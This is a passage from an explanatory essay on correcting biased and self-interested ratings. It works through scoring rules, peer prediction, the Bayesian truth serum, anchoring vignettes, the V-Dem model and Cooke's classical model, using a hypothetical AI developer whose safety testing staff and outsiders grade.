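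*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports similar experiments with an online sample in 2008 and workers from the website Mechanical Turk in 2012. According to Prior and colleagues' comparison, payment reduced the gap between the parties by slightly more than half. In the second experiment, some participants could also earn money by answering "don't know", and the gap shrank further.

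The two results aren't directly comparable, because Bullock and colleagues excluded questions on which unpaid Democrats and Republicans already agreed, and measured the difference between the parties' answers instead of the direction of the errors. Still, the "don't know" result suggests that some people who give partisan answers don't know the truth and guess in their party's favour, rather than hiding what they know. The quadratic rule already pays raters for admitting ignorance, since one who answers 50% is guaranteed three-quarters of the maximum.

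### Is the remaining gap sincere?

Prior and colleagues see their result as good news for democracy, because it suggests that many partisans can recognise awkward facts. Other researchers disagree about how much of the gap is insincere. The review *Partisan Bias in Surveys* concludes that differences in answers often do not reflect sincere, considered differences in belief, but that it is hard to tell what causes them.

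Some later experiments found less insincerity. Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies*, tried several ways of discouraging insincere answers about political rumours, such as the claim that Barack Obama is a Muslim, and found only limited evidence that people were endorsing rumours they did not believe. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, paid for correct answers and let people search for information before answering. They found that cheerleading widened the partisan gap only modestly.

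The largest body of evidence suggests a smaller effect than the 2015 experiments did. The political scientist Matthew Graham reanalysed 44 studies with 242 survey questions and attributed about a quarter of the measured bias to people giving more partisan answers than they believe (summarised in PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*). The share varies by subject and period. Another study by Graham, reported in Dolan (2025), suggests that partisan differences over the economy after Donald Trump's return to office may be sincere.

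When someone changes their answer, that does not prove the new one is sincere, either. *Expressive Survey Responding* argues that people often use factual claims interchangeably to justify a fixed loyalty. If making one claim has a downside, they can drop it and remain just as loyal. An Alder engineer might admit, for money, that outside testers had only five days, but still give the testing an 80 on the grounds that the internal team was excellent. The organiser would then have a more accurate account of the testing but the same inflated grade.

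People who answer sincerely can also differ in how sure they are. Graham and Yair (2023) found that people who endorsed the false claim that Trump won the 2020 election believed it more firmly than other political misperceptions, but noted that sincere respondents may still have doubts. This is a reason to ask Alder's raters for probabilities, which can distinguish an engineer who is 95% sure from one who is 60% sure.

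If Alder's insiders are 20 points too generous, removing between a quarter and a half of this bias would leave 10 to 15 points. This is a rough guide, because the survey respondents had no shares or careers at stake and Alder's staff might react differently to payment. The organiser should also include an appeal for accuracy, whatever payment it offers, because an appeal costs almost nothing.

### Questions that never settle

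Proper scoring rules need an outcome, and some important questions about Alder never have one. Suppose the organiser asks 150 employees whether managers take safety objections seriously. No event will prove either answer correct, so any reward has to depend on what other people say.

One approach is *peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005. The organiser treats each person's answer as a forecast of what a randomly chosen colleague will say, and pays the person according to its accuracy. This can reward honesty because a person's own experience is evidence about what others have seen.

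For example, suppose everyone thinks that Alder's culture is equally likely to be good or bad. In a good culture 10% of employees would honestly answer no, and in a bad one 40% would. An engineer whose own answer is no should think there is an 80% chance that the culture is bad, since 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. She should expect 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% of her colleagues to answer no. The same calculation gives 22% for an engineer whose own answer is yes. The organiser converts a no into a forecast of 34% and a yes into one of 22%, then pays each engineer for her forecast by the quadratic rule. If her colleagues answer honestly, an engineer gets the better forecast by answering honestly too.

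But the reward for honesty is small. A false answer moves the forecast by only 12 points, so with *b* = $250 it costs the employee 250 × 0.12² = $3.60 on average. The organiser would need to offer almost $7,000 per answer to outweigh a $100 gain from a yes. The organiser must also know the 10% and 40% figures.

#### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, which does not require the organiser to know those figures. Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Someone who gives answer *k* and predicts a share *yⱼ* for each answer *j* scores

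ln(*x̄ₖ* / *ȳₖ*) + α Σ *x̄ⱼ* ln(*yⱼ* / *x̄ⱼ*)

The actual share of people who give an answer is *x̄*, and *ȳ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The first part of the score rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions, weighted by a positive number α that the organiser chooses.

It may seem odd to reward answers for being surprisingly common, but the example shows why this can favour honesty. Suppose that 40% of employees answer no. Those who answered no predicted 34% and the others predicted 22%, so the geometric mean of the predictions is 0.34^0.4 × 0.22^0.6 = 0.262. A no then scores ln(0.40 / 0.262) = 0.42. The first part of the score in each case is:

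| Answer | If 40% answer no | If 10% answer no |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.42 | −0.83 |
| Yes | −0.20 | 0.16 |

An engineer whose honest answer is no gives the first case an 80% chance. She expects 0.8 × 0.42 − 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.17 if she tells the truth and −0.12 if she lies. An engineer whose honest answer is yes gives the first case a 40% chance, and expects 0.02 if she tells the truth and −0.33 if she lies. Both do better by being honest, provided that everyone else is honest too. The method also assumes many respondents who start with the same expectations, so it would suit a survey of 150 employees better than a panel of 12.

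The best-known test in the field is a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 academic psychologists by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec. It asked about questionable research practices, such as leaving out studies that didn't work. The researchers told some respondents that answers the truth serum judged more truthful would lead to a larger donation to a charity of their choice. These respondents generally admitted to more, especially for the more serious practices. That is encouraging for a survey of Alder's staff, who also have reasons to hide what they have seen. But nobody could check the answers, and the respondents may have reacted to being told that honesty would be rewarded rather than to the formula, which few people would work through.

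#### Reciprocal scoring

In *reciprocal scoring*, raters predict another group's typical answer and earn money for coming close. If a rater thinks the other group is skilled and honest and has the same evidence, the best prediction is the rater's own best estimate. Because payment doesn't depend on the actual outcome, the method can be used for forecasts about events a century away or policies that nobody will try.

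Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock tested the method in 2021. On questions whose outcomes later became known, forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored on the outcomes. In another study, two separate teams used the method to estimate how much various policies would reduce deaths from COVID-19, and they reached similar answers. The first result is better evidence for the method, because two teams can agree on a wrong answer. Neither study deliberately recruited people who would gain from a particular answer.

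### When a whole group wants the same answer

All three methods depend on other people being honest, and Alder's staff may have a shared reason not to be. If they all agree to answer yes, peer prediction treats each yes as a forecast that a colleague has a 22% chance of answering no. Since nobody answers no, each person receives 250 × (1 − 0.22²) = $237.90. If everyone answered honestly, the average payment would be $203.80, so colluding would earn each of them about $34 more, before counting any gain in the value of their shares.

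This problem also occurs in practice. In a 2014 experiment by Xi Alice Gao and colleagues, online workers with no outside interest in the results were paid either through peer prediction or a fixed amount. Most of those with fixed pay told the truth, but those paid through peer prediction often learned to earn money by agreeing on answers that revealed nothing about what they had seen.

The truth serum doesn't solve the problem. If α is 1, everyone's scores always add up to zero, so staff who agree on a false yes lose nothing on average, while a lone dissenter may lose. Suppose 149 of the 150 employees answer yes, and all 150 predict that 1% will answer no. The one honest no makes up only 0.67% of the answers, so the first part of that employee's score is ln(0.0067 / 0.01) = −0.41. Staff don't need to meet to arrange this, because yes is the obvious answer if each of them expects colleagues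 to protect the company.

Pairing raters from different groups makes collusion harder, since Alder's engineers can't easily agree on answers with users or affected families. But it helps only if the other group is honest. Suppose the organiser scores employees against members of affected groups, who all answer no because a poor rating would help their cause. An employee would then earn $43.20 more for a no than for a yes, whatever he had seen at work, so the pairing would replace the employees' bias with that of the affected groups.

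Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness. An insider who thinks Alder's testing deserves 65 might expect auditors to say 70 and affected groups to say 35. He would report 70 instead of 65 if the organiser paired him with the auditors, and 35 if it paired him with the affected groups. Similarly, a skeptic in the 2023 project on AI risk could have predicted the concerned group's 20% without believing it.

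The groups also need to have seen related things. Users know almost nothing about how managers treat objections, so their answers would be a poor check on whether an engineer answered honestly. The best partner for an insider is someone who saw the same events but has a different interest or, preferably, none, such as an outside tester who sat in the same meetings. If no such person exists, it is safer to pay the insider a fixed fee for answering and use seed questions to measure the insider's bias.

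### Markets with interested traders

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate of how likely the event is. An organiser can also use a *market scoring rule*, under which each trader replaces the current probability with a new one, receives the score for it and pays the previous trader's score. A trader therefore gains by moving the probability closer to the truth.

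A trader with an outside interest can still push the market the wrong way. With *b* = $250, an Alder shareholder who thinks the probability is 50% expects to lose $10 by moving the market from 50% to 70%, which is worthwhile if he gains $20 elsewhere from the higher number. But another trader who thinks the probability is 50% can expect to gain $10 by moving the market back. Other traders therefore tend to correct the market if they have the same knowledge and enough money. If only Alder's staff know how the tests are going, and they all own shares, nobody else can be confident of profiting by correcting them.

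In a laboratory experiment that Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published in 2006, some traders earned more if the price ended up high. The other traders knew that these manipulators were present and which way they wanted to push the price. They allowed for the bias, so the manipulators did not make the market less accurate. The organiser of an Alder market could help traders make a similar allowance by telling them how many insiders are taking part and what those insiders stand to gain.

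Boutilier briefly considers adding his compensation rules to such a market. An ordinary market scoring rule is cheap because each trader pays the one before, so the organiser pays only the last. If the traders have interests of their own, the organiser may have to subsidise each of them separately, or some will prefer to leave the current forecast unchanged. The organiser would also have to know every trader's interests, which is even harder than knowing one engineer's.

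The law may exclude the traders who know the most. In the United States, federal rules on commodity trading, which also cover many prediction-market contracts, forbid trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its owner. An employee who bet on a delay after seeing Alder's failed tests could break that rule as well as his contract. If Alder's shares are publicly traded, the same information could also raise problems under securities law. Play money would avoid most of the financial rules, but employees' trades could still reveal confidential information. An organiser would need legal advice and Alder's written permission before letting employees take part.

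## Correcting for severity, scale use and interest

Private answers and payments for accuracy remove only some exaggeration, and they don't make harsh and lenient raters use the scale in the same way. The organiser may therefore want to correct the scores after collecting them. A simple model lists what there is to correct:

rating = true quality + rater's severity + interest in this company + noise

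Severity is the constant amount a rater adds to every company's score, positive for a lenient rater and negative for a harsh one. Interest applies only to companies whose rating matters to the rater. Noise covers passing errors, such as misreading a test report. The model has no separate term for differences in what raters know or value, so these end up in the other terms, where an organiser can easily mistake them for bias.

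### Why more ratings don't solve the problem

The insiders' score of 80 could reflect only the quality of the safety practices, or it could be 60 points for quality, 12 from leniency and 8 from the insiders' own interests. We can't tell which from the ratings alone, however we analyze them.

Even without noise, the organiser has four group averages for Alder and nine unknowns: Alder's quality, four severities and four interests. Rating more companies widens the gap. Each new company adds four averages but five unknowns, because it has its own quality and each group may have a different interest in it. With nine companies, there are 36 averages and 49 unknowns.

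If no group had any interest, the 36 averages would have to determine only 13 unknowns, the nine companies' quality and the four groups' severity. But raising every quality by 10 points and lowering every severity by 10 would still fit the data equally well. The organiser could learn from the ratings that insiders are 7 points more lenient than auditors, but not which group is closer to the truth. For that, the organiser needs a *fixed point*, at least one case whose score is known from another source.

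General leniency is hardest to distinguish from favoritism when insiders rate only their own employer. An Alder engineer who adds 12 points to every company gives the same answers as one who adds 12 points only to Alder. Asking them to rate a competitor as well doesn't fully solve this, since they may gain if the competitor does badly.

### Anchoring vignettes

Health surveys have a similar problem. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes the economist Amartya Sen on the Indian state of Kerala, which had the country's longest life expectancy but also its highest rate of self-reported illness. People in Bihar reported the least illness, although they died younger and had poor medical care. People in the two states presumably judged their health by different standards.

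King and colleagues' solution is the *anchoring vignette*, a short description of an invented case that everyone scores on the same scale as the real one. In a survey about political influence, for example, respondents rate how much say they have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. They then answer the same question about several invented people who lack clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and will win, while Moses can't vote and suffers in silence. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in their answers reflect differences in how they use the scale.

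Not everyone has to score the vignettes. Salomon, Tandon and Murray (2004), in *Comparability of self rated health*, collected health ratings from 3,012 adults in six countries but vignette ratings from only 406 of them. Asking everyone is safer for a panel as small and divided as Alder's.

The method depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that each rater uses the scale the same way for the vignettes and the real case. *Vignette equivalence* means that all raters understand a vignette to describe the same level of quality, apart from random error.

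For Alder, the organiser could write two vignettes about testing before release:

> A developer's own specialists spent four days trying to get dangerous answers from a new model. They found five serious faults, and the developer fixed three. Nobody outside the company tested the model.

A developer's own specialists spent ten days on the same task, and outside specialists spent four. The developer fixed every serious fault they found, but nobody outside the company checked the fixes.

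Suppose testing specialists with no ties to any developer give these vignettes reference scores of 40 and 60. The four groups then score them as follows.

| Group | Vignette worth 40 | Vignette worth 60 | Severity | Alder, raw | Alder, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 52 | 72 | +12 | 80 | 68 |
| Auditors | 45 | 65 | +5 | 70 | 65 |
| Users | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Affected groups | 30 | 50 | −10 | 35 | 45 |

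The corrections nearly cancel, so the mean only falls from 61.25 to 59.5, but the gap between the highest and lowest groups shrinks from 45 points to 23. About half of the original disagreement therefore came from how the groups use the scale.

The corrected scores also depend on the reference scores the specialists gave the vignettes. If those had been 45 and 65, every corrected score would be 5 points higher, though the gap would still be 23 points. An organiser who doubts the reference scores can instead publish how each group ranked Alder against the two vignettes, which is simpler and doesn't require them. Insiders and auditors both placed Alder above the better vignette, users placed it level with that vignette, and affected groups placed it between the two.

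Two vignettes are better than one because some raters stretch the scale. If insiders had scored the vignettes 50 and 80, they would have stretched a 20-point difference to 30. Their 80 for Alder would then correspond to 60, but subtracting their average excess of 15 would give 65. A third vignette worth about 80 would also help, because the insiders actually scored Alder above both vignettes, and the correction assumes they are equally lenient that high on the scale.

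The corrections are also subject to chance error. If individual scores for a vignette have a standard deviation of 10 points and six insiders score two vignettes each, the 12-point estimate rests on 12 scores and has a standard error of about 10 / √12 = 2.9 points. The organiser should include this error in the uncertainty of the corrected score.

#### A vignette has no shareholders

Vignettes correct for how people use the scale, but not for their stake in Alder. An employee with Alder shares loses nothing by giving an invented developer a 40. If he judges invented companies more strictly than his own employer, he violates response consistency, and the correction does not remove the difference. Either of the two earlier explanations could therefore still account for the smaller gap that remains in Alder's scores. Alder's testing may deserve 68, with the other groups missing some of the evidence,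 or it may deserve 60, with interest adding 8 points to the insiders' score.

Raters who understand the method could use it to help Alder. If insiders deliberately scored the vignettes 30 and 50, the organiser would conclude that they were 10 points too harsh and raise their rating of Alder from 80 to 90. King and colleagues recommend asking for the real rating before the vignettes and presenting the vignettes in random order. An organiser worried about manipulation could also collect the vignette scores months earlier, in an exercise that doesn't mention Alder.

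Vignette equivalence can fail too. An engineer may take "outside specialists" to mean independent researchers, while a member of an affected group imagines consultants who need Alder's next contract. A difference in values can also look like severity. Suppose affected groups match the reference on a vignette about weapons testing but score 20 points below it on one where the developer neglected users in distress. Their average would be 10 points low because they object to a particular kind of neglect, not because they rate everything severely. Adding 10 points to their rating of Alder to correct for severity would remove an opinion the organiser should report. Separate vignettes for different kinds of harm would show whether this is happening.

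### How V-Dem compares thousands of experts

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, has more than 4,200 experts who rate countries on questions such as how free citizens are from political killings. Typically about five experts rate each country independently, and most experts rate only one country. They choose from ordered categories, which for political killings run from 0 (the state kills opponents systematically) to 4 (such killings don't happen). *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) points out that one expert's "somewhat" may be another's "mostly".

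Their model treats the true level *z* as a point on a continuous scale. Expert *r* perceives it with an error of typical size *σᵣ*, then chooses the category that the perceived level falls into. Experts have their own *thresholds* between categories, written *τ*. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of a standard error (in V-Dem's case, the normal distribution), the probability of choosing category *k* is

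*F*((*τᵣ,ₖ* − *z*) / *σᵣ*) − *F*((*τᵣ,ₖ₋₁* − *z*) / *σᵣ*)

Suppose three auditors grade Alder's testing as poor, fair or good, and its true level is 0.5. The first two both have a typical error of 0.5, but the first calls anything above 0.3 good, while the second requires 0.8. The first has a 66% chance of saying "good" and the second a 27% chance, although they perceive the testing equally accurately. The third auditor is as lenient as the first but has a typical error of 2. If Alder's testing deteriorated to −0.5, the chance of a "good" would fall from 66% to 5% for the first auditor but only from 54% to 34% for the third, so the third auditor's grades are much weaker evidence about Alder's testing.

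The model estimates thresholds and errors together from all the ratings, and gives more weight to experts with smaller errors. It would suit letter grades for AI developers because it doesn't assume that the step from D to C is the same size as the step from B to A. But V-Dem can't check its experts' ratings against known answers, so it estimates each expert's reliability from how well their ratings fit with everyone else's. If one frank engineer reports that Alder's testing got worse while her five colleagues report that it improved, such a model would probably treat her as unreliable. Weighting raters by accuracy avoids this problem, but requires known outcomes.

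#### Bridges between countries

V-Dem faces the same difficulty as an organiser whose insiders rate only Alder. Five experts on Norway can be compared with each other, but if none of them rates another country, nobody can tell whether they are strict or lenient by world standards. The project recruits *bridge coders*, who rate a second country over a long period, and asks others to rate several more countries for a single year. Since 2016 it has also used vignettes, which everyone can score without knowing a particular country. V-Dem replaced about a fifth of the vignettes in 2018 after experts had ranked them inconsistently.

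Ratings of different AI developers can be linked through people who know more than one of them, such as auditors who have examined several companies and engineers who have worked at two. The engineers may still have friends or shares at both, so their ratings are better evidence of how raters use the scale than of how interests affect ratings.

Where the bridges are missing, the V-Dem model starts from the experts' raw average and moves away from it only if other data justify it. Pemstein and colleagues chose this starting point because the usual one, the middle of the scale, lowered the estimates for northern European countries that every expert had given top marks. They acknowledge that their choice leaves differences in scale use uncorrected where bridging is sparse. If only a developer's own staff had rated it, the same rule would produce an estimate that looked sophisticated but was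 close to the staff's own score.

V-Dem is more cautious about repeated ratings. If no expert changes a country's score for 30 years, the model counts those years as one observation, because the experts probably judged the whole period at once. Likewise, an organiser should not treat four identical quarterly scores from Alder's staff as four independent confirmations.

### When all the experts drift together

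Pemstein and colleagues write that their model "largely assumes away the potential for systematic rater biases" other than differences in thresholds. That assumption can matter a lot, as it does in a dispute about whether democracy is declining.

V-Dem's scores show a modest worldwide decline in democracy over the past decade. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for the same decline in facts that require little judgement, and mostly didn't find it. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and leaders' attempts to evade term limits show no clear trend. (The number of journalists in jail did rise, but the number murdered fell.) Little and Meng suggest that heavy media coverage of threats to democracy may have led experts everywhere to become more pessimistic. In that case,

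change in average score = real change + change in shared bias

The V-Dem model can correct for an expert who is always strict, but if all the experts become stricter at once, it can't separate that shift from a change in what they are rating. Suppose a scandal at another company makes all of Alder's raters 8 points stricter. Alder's corrected mean would fall from 59.5 to 51.5 even if its testing hadn't changed, and the raters would agree with each other as closely as before.

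V-Dem's researchers concede this point. In their reply, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, say that the model probably couldn't adjust if all of a country's experts became stricter together. They therefore looked for signs of shared pessimism in other ways:

- A general gloom should lower scores nearly everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 only 32 countries clearly declined on V-Dem's main index, 11 improved, and more than 100 showed no clear change.
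- Gloomier experts might also lower their own past scores. Fewer than 1.4% revised any score for the variables in the index from 2019 onwards, and the revisions weren't consistently downward.
- Yearly changes in different countries have not become more alike, as they would if one mood were driving them all.
- Experts' disagreements showed little sign of ideological bias.

These checks make a large, uniform bias unlikely, but they could miss a bias that affects only some ratings. For example, experts might become harsher only about countries where the evidence is ambiguous, and few people revise old answers even after changing their minds. Knutsen and colleagues' stronger objection to Little and Meng's alternative is that a leader who controls the press and the courts can undermine democracy without breaking any rule that appears in the objective data. The objective data also involve judgement.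 In one of the election datasets that Little and Meng used, pairs of coders agreed in 83% of cases on average.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) later tested the claim more directly in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, an experiment with 334 of V-Dem's experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. To bring any global pessimism to mind, the researchers asked a random half a question about the world before asking them to judge the trend in their own country. This half rated their country's trend at 0.31 on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), while the other half rated it at 0.35. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.11 to 0.02, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

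The same prompt did make experts gloomier about the quality of local restaurants, by 0.08. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can separate world trends from the subject they know best. That may be right, but the interval for democracy also includes a fall of 0.08. Changing the order of two questions is also a very mild treatment compared with the ten years of news that both halves had already seen.

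Several of these researchers run V-Dem, so the result could affect their reputations. They registered most of their analyses in advance and got comments on the design from Little and Meng, which are good safeguards. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues also found no sign of such a bias in 19 waves of a different survey, of experts on American democracy, although they say they couldn't test the hypothesis directly.

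This evidence came from objective records, revision histories and an experiment, not from the measurement model. An organiser who suspects that raters share a bias about Alder would need similar outside evidence, and using the same vignettes every year is an inexpensive way to get some. If the vignette scores fall by 8 points along with Alder's, the raters' standards have probably changed. But if the scandal has only made raters suspect that Alder is hiding something, the vignette scores will stay the same and Alder's 8-point fall will look like a real decline.

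### What elections do for pollsters

Polling firms differ in whom they reach and how they adjust the answers, so one firm's polls may consistently show more support for a party than other firms' polls do. Analysts call this the firm's *house effect*, and it corresponds to severity in the rating model.

Suppose three firms poll at the same time, just before an election, and put a candidate at 52%, 50% and 48%. If the samples are large and the gaps were similar in earlier weeks, chance is an unlikely explanation. The polls show that the first firm's figure is 4 points above the third's, but not which is right. If the candidate then wins 47%, the house effects are +5, +3 and +1 points. Adjusting each firm to the average of the three would have put them all at 50%, which is 3 points too high.

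This happened in the 2020 American presidential election, when national polls overstated Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump by about 4 points on average. Comparing the polls with each other could not have revealed the error. Even an election result is an imperfect anchor for correcting the next election's polls, because polling firms change their methods and different voters refuse to answer.

For Alder, the closest equivalent to an election result is an independently checked fact, such as how many serious faults it fixed. The organiser can use such facts for seed questions about the company. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the vignette method, gives similar examples of outside anchors, including public voting records and medical tests. Unlike vignettes, questions about Alder itself can reveal a rater's interest in Alder. But an employee who overestimates the number of fixed faults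 by 10% has not necessarily added 10 points to his grade for testing, so even with a good anchor for the facts, the organiser still has to make a judgement about the grade.

### Subtracting a bias that nobody has measured

If no anchor exists, the organiser can estimate the bias, with a margin of uncertainty, and adjust the score for both. Medical researchers do this when the available studies are flawed. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the evidence behind a British decision about care in pregnancy. Only one of the studies was a randomised trial, and many compared patients with earlier patients. The researchers asked experts how far each study's weaknesses might have distorted its result and, separately, how far its patients and doses differed from those in Britain.

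Turner and colleagues report that adjusting for bias moved the combined estimate about 10% further from "no effect" and almost tripled its variance. The treatment looked slightly better, but the evidence became much less certain. Someone who assumed that flawed studies always exaggerate effects would have corrected the estimate in the wrong direction.

For Alder, the organiser starts from the insiders' corrected score of 68. Suppose it has a standard error of 4, which includes the uncertainty in the vignette correction. The organiser judges that interest adds another 10 points, give or take 8. The adjusted score and its standard error are

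68 − 10 = 58

√(4² + 8²) = √80 ≈ 9

After the adjustment, the 95% range for Alder's quality runs from about 40 to 76, compared with 60 to 76 before. The earlier range was too narrow because it included only chance errors and set the effect of the insiders' interest to zero. Recruiting more insiders would hardly narrow the new range. Four times as many might cut the standard error from 4 to 2, but the total would still be √(2² + 8²) = 8.2, because averaging more ratings doesn't remove a bias the raters share.

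The 10 points must cover only the leniency that the vignettes missed. If whoever chooses the figure bases it on insiders' general optimism, the organiser will subtract some of that leniency twice. The organiser should also make a similar judgement for the auditors, users and affected groups, since adjusting only the insiders' ratings would bias the result against Alder.

#### Who chooses the number

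The adjusted score depends heavily on who chooses the prior, which is the statisticians' term for a judgement made before seeing the data. Three people could reach very different results from the same 68:

| Who judges the insiders' interest | Judgement | Adjusted score | Standard error | Chance that Alder deserves more than 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0, give or take 4 | 68 | 5.7 | Over 99% |
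| The organiser | 10, give or take 8 | 58 | 8.9 | 81% |
| A campaign group | 20, give or take 8 | 48 | 8.9 | 41% |

The choice of prior for each group's bias could let the raters' interests back into the rating, so neither Alder nor its critics should make it. The organiser should not make it after seeing the scores either, since it would then be easy to pick whatever figure gives a plausible result. It is better to ask several people with no stake in Alder, separately and in advance, to describe each group's likely bias and give their reasons. The published rating should also show the result under other priors. It also helps readers to know how large the bias would have to be to change a conclusion. For instance, the insiders' adjusted score would fall below 50 only if interest accounted for more than 18 of their 68 points.

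Past data would be a better basis for these adjustments than opinion. In medicine, Rhodes, Turner and colleagues, in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*, aim to combine data on the size of biases across a large collection of earlier analyses with expert assessment of each trial. Ratings of AI developers have no comparable collection yet. Organisers could begin one by publishing how far each group's answers to seed questions were from the correct answers, for many companies over several years. Until then, a prior such as 10 points is an informed guess. Moore and colleagues' experiments show that a role can shift people's judgement even without a financial reward, but they don't measure how large that shift would be on a scale for AI testing.

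#### Correcting away what insiders know

A correction can also make the rating worse. If Alder deserves 68 and the insiders know this because they watched six weeks of tests, subtracting 10 points makes a correct rating wrong. Even the direction of a bias can be hard to guess, as the nuclear cost estimates showed.

Suppose the organiser thinks there is a 30% chance that a rater's interest added 10 points to a score and a 70% chance that it added nothing. Subtracting the full 10 points gives an expected squared error of 0.7 × 10² = 70, while leaving the score alone gives 0.3 × 10² = 30. The correction with the lowest expected squared error is the size of the possible bias multiplied by its probability, 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, which reduces the error to 21.

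If the organiser measures the insiders' interest by their distance from a group with less at stake, and subtracts it, the corrected score will always equal that group's score, whatever the insiders have seen, and there will be no point in asking them. The insiders are at 68 and the users at 60, so attributing the 8 points to interest and subtracting them gives 60, the users' score.

Comparing people with the same knowledge but different stakes is more informative. If testers with large shareholdings give Alder 72 and testers who attended the same meetings but own almost no shares give it 64, the 8-point gap is much better evidence that interest affects the scores. It isn't conclusive, because the large shareholders may have joined earlier and know more, and both groups may want to protect their jobs. The organiser can also look at the pattern of scores within a criterion. Loyalty tends to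 raise all of a rater's scores, whereas a rater drawing on real knowledge will usually praise some tests and criticise others. If an auditor finds that the tests the insiders criticised were the weak ones, the organiser has less reason to take 10 points off their score for the rest.

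## Weighting raters by track record

Suppose insiders and users each estimate the probability of ten claims about Alder, and six of the claims prove true. The insiders give 95% to each of the six true claims and 55% to each of the four false ones. The users can't tell which claims are true and give 60% to all ten.

The users have no bias, since 60% of the claims did prove true. The insiders gave 79% on average, which is 19 points too high. But the insiders have the better Brier score:

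Insiders: (6 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.55²) / 10 = 0.1225

Users: (6 × 0.40² + 4 × 0.60²) / 10 = 0.24

A plain average of the biased insiders' and the neutral group's forecasts has a Brier score of 0.163, which is worse than the insiders' forecasts score alone. If the organiser subtracts 19 percentage points from each of the insiders' forecasts, they become 76% and 36%, and the Brier score falls to 0.0864.

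The organiser chose that correction after seeing the outcomes, so it was bound to improve the score on these ten claims and still has to be tested on new ones. With ten claims, the estimate of 19 points has a standard error of about 10. Subtracting 19 points will help on new claims only if the insiders are more than 9.5 points too high on them. If they are 5 points too high, the correction leaves them 14 points too low.

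A rater's bias is therefore a poor reason to ignore them. The organiser needs to find out how much each rater knows, and answers to seed questions are the most direct evidence of that.

### Cooke's classical model

In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method of weighting experts by their answers to seed questions. Analysts have since used his *classical model* to assess nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

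Experts usually answer each seed question with their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which create four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values fall in the first interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the last.

The *calibration score* measures how well the results match those percentages. If *sₖ* is the share of true values that fell in interval *k*, *pₖ* is the expected share and *N* is the number of questions, the analyst calculates

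*T* = 2*N* Σ *sₖ* ln(*sₖ* / *pₖ*)

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten questions, some possible results are:

| True values in each interval | *T* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
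| 0, 4, 4, 2 | 3.66 | 0.30 |
| 3, 3, 3, 1 | 7.27 | 0.06 |

For the second row, the empty intervals contribute nothing, so *T* = 20 × ln(0.5 / 0.45) = 2.11. The expert in the last row is overconfident, because four of the ten true values fell outside the expert's ranges, when only one in ten should. No expert can score above 0.83 with ten questions, because a higher score would require a fractional number of true values in an interval.

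An expert could get a respectable calibration score with very wide ranges, so the model also has an *information score*. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers every expert's percentiles and the true value, then extends it by 10% at each end. If interval *k* takes up a share *rₖ* of this range, the expert's information is

Σ *pₖ* ln(*pₖ* / *rₖ*)

Suppose the question is how many days Alder took to fix a fault, and the answer is 22. An engineer gives 15, 20 and 25 days, and a user gives 5, 20 and 45. The analyst widens the range of 5 to 45 to 1 to 49, and the formula gives the engineer 1.11 and the user 0.05. The analyst then averages each rater's figures over all seed questions.

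An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, but experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off by trying different values, scoring each resulting combination of experts on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeping the value whose combination scores best.

If the rater with a calibration score of 0.55 has an information score of 0.5, and the overconfident rater has scores of 0.06 and 1.5, the products are 0.275 and about 0.09. The first rater then gets about three-quarters of the weight despite being much less informative, and gets all of it if the cut-off is 0.1. Calibration usually affects the weights more than information does because calibration scores vary much more. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 studies in which the best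 expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

#### What happens to a biased insider

The classical model doesn't correct experts' biases, which is a problem for an organiser who wants to use what insiders know. Suppose high answers to ten questions would make Alder look good, and a loyal engineer sets all her ranges too high. If the four intervals, from lowest to highest, contain 4, 4, 2 and 0 of the true values, her calibration score is 0.006 and she gets almost no weight, even though shifting her ranges down might make them excellent. Colson and Cooke prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration", partly because engineers tend to assume that the model adjusts experts' answers the way they would adjust an instrument.

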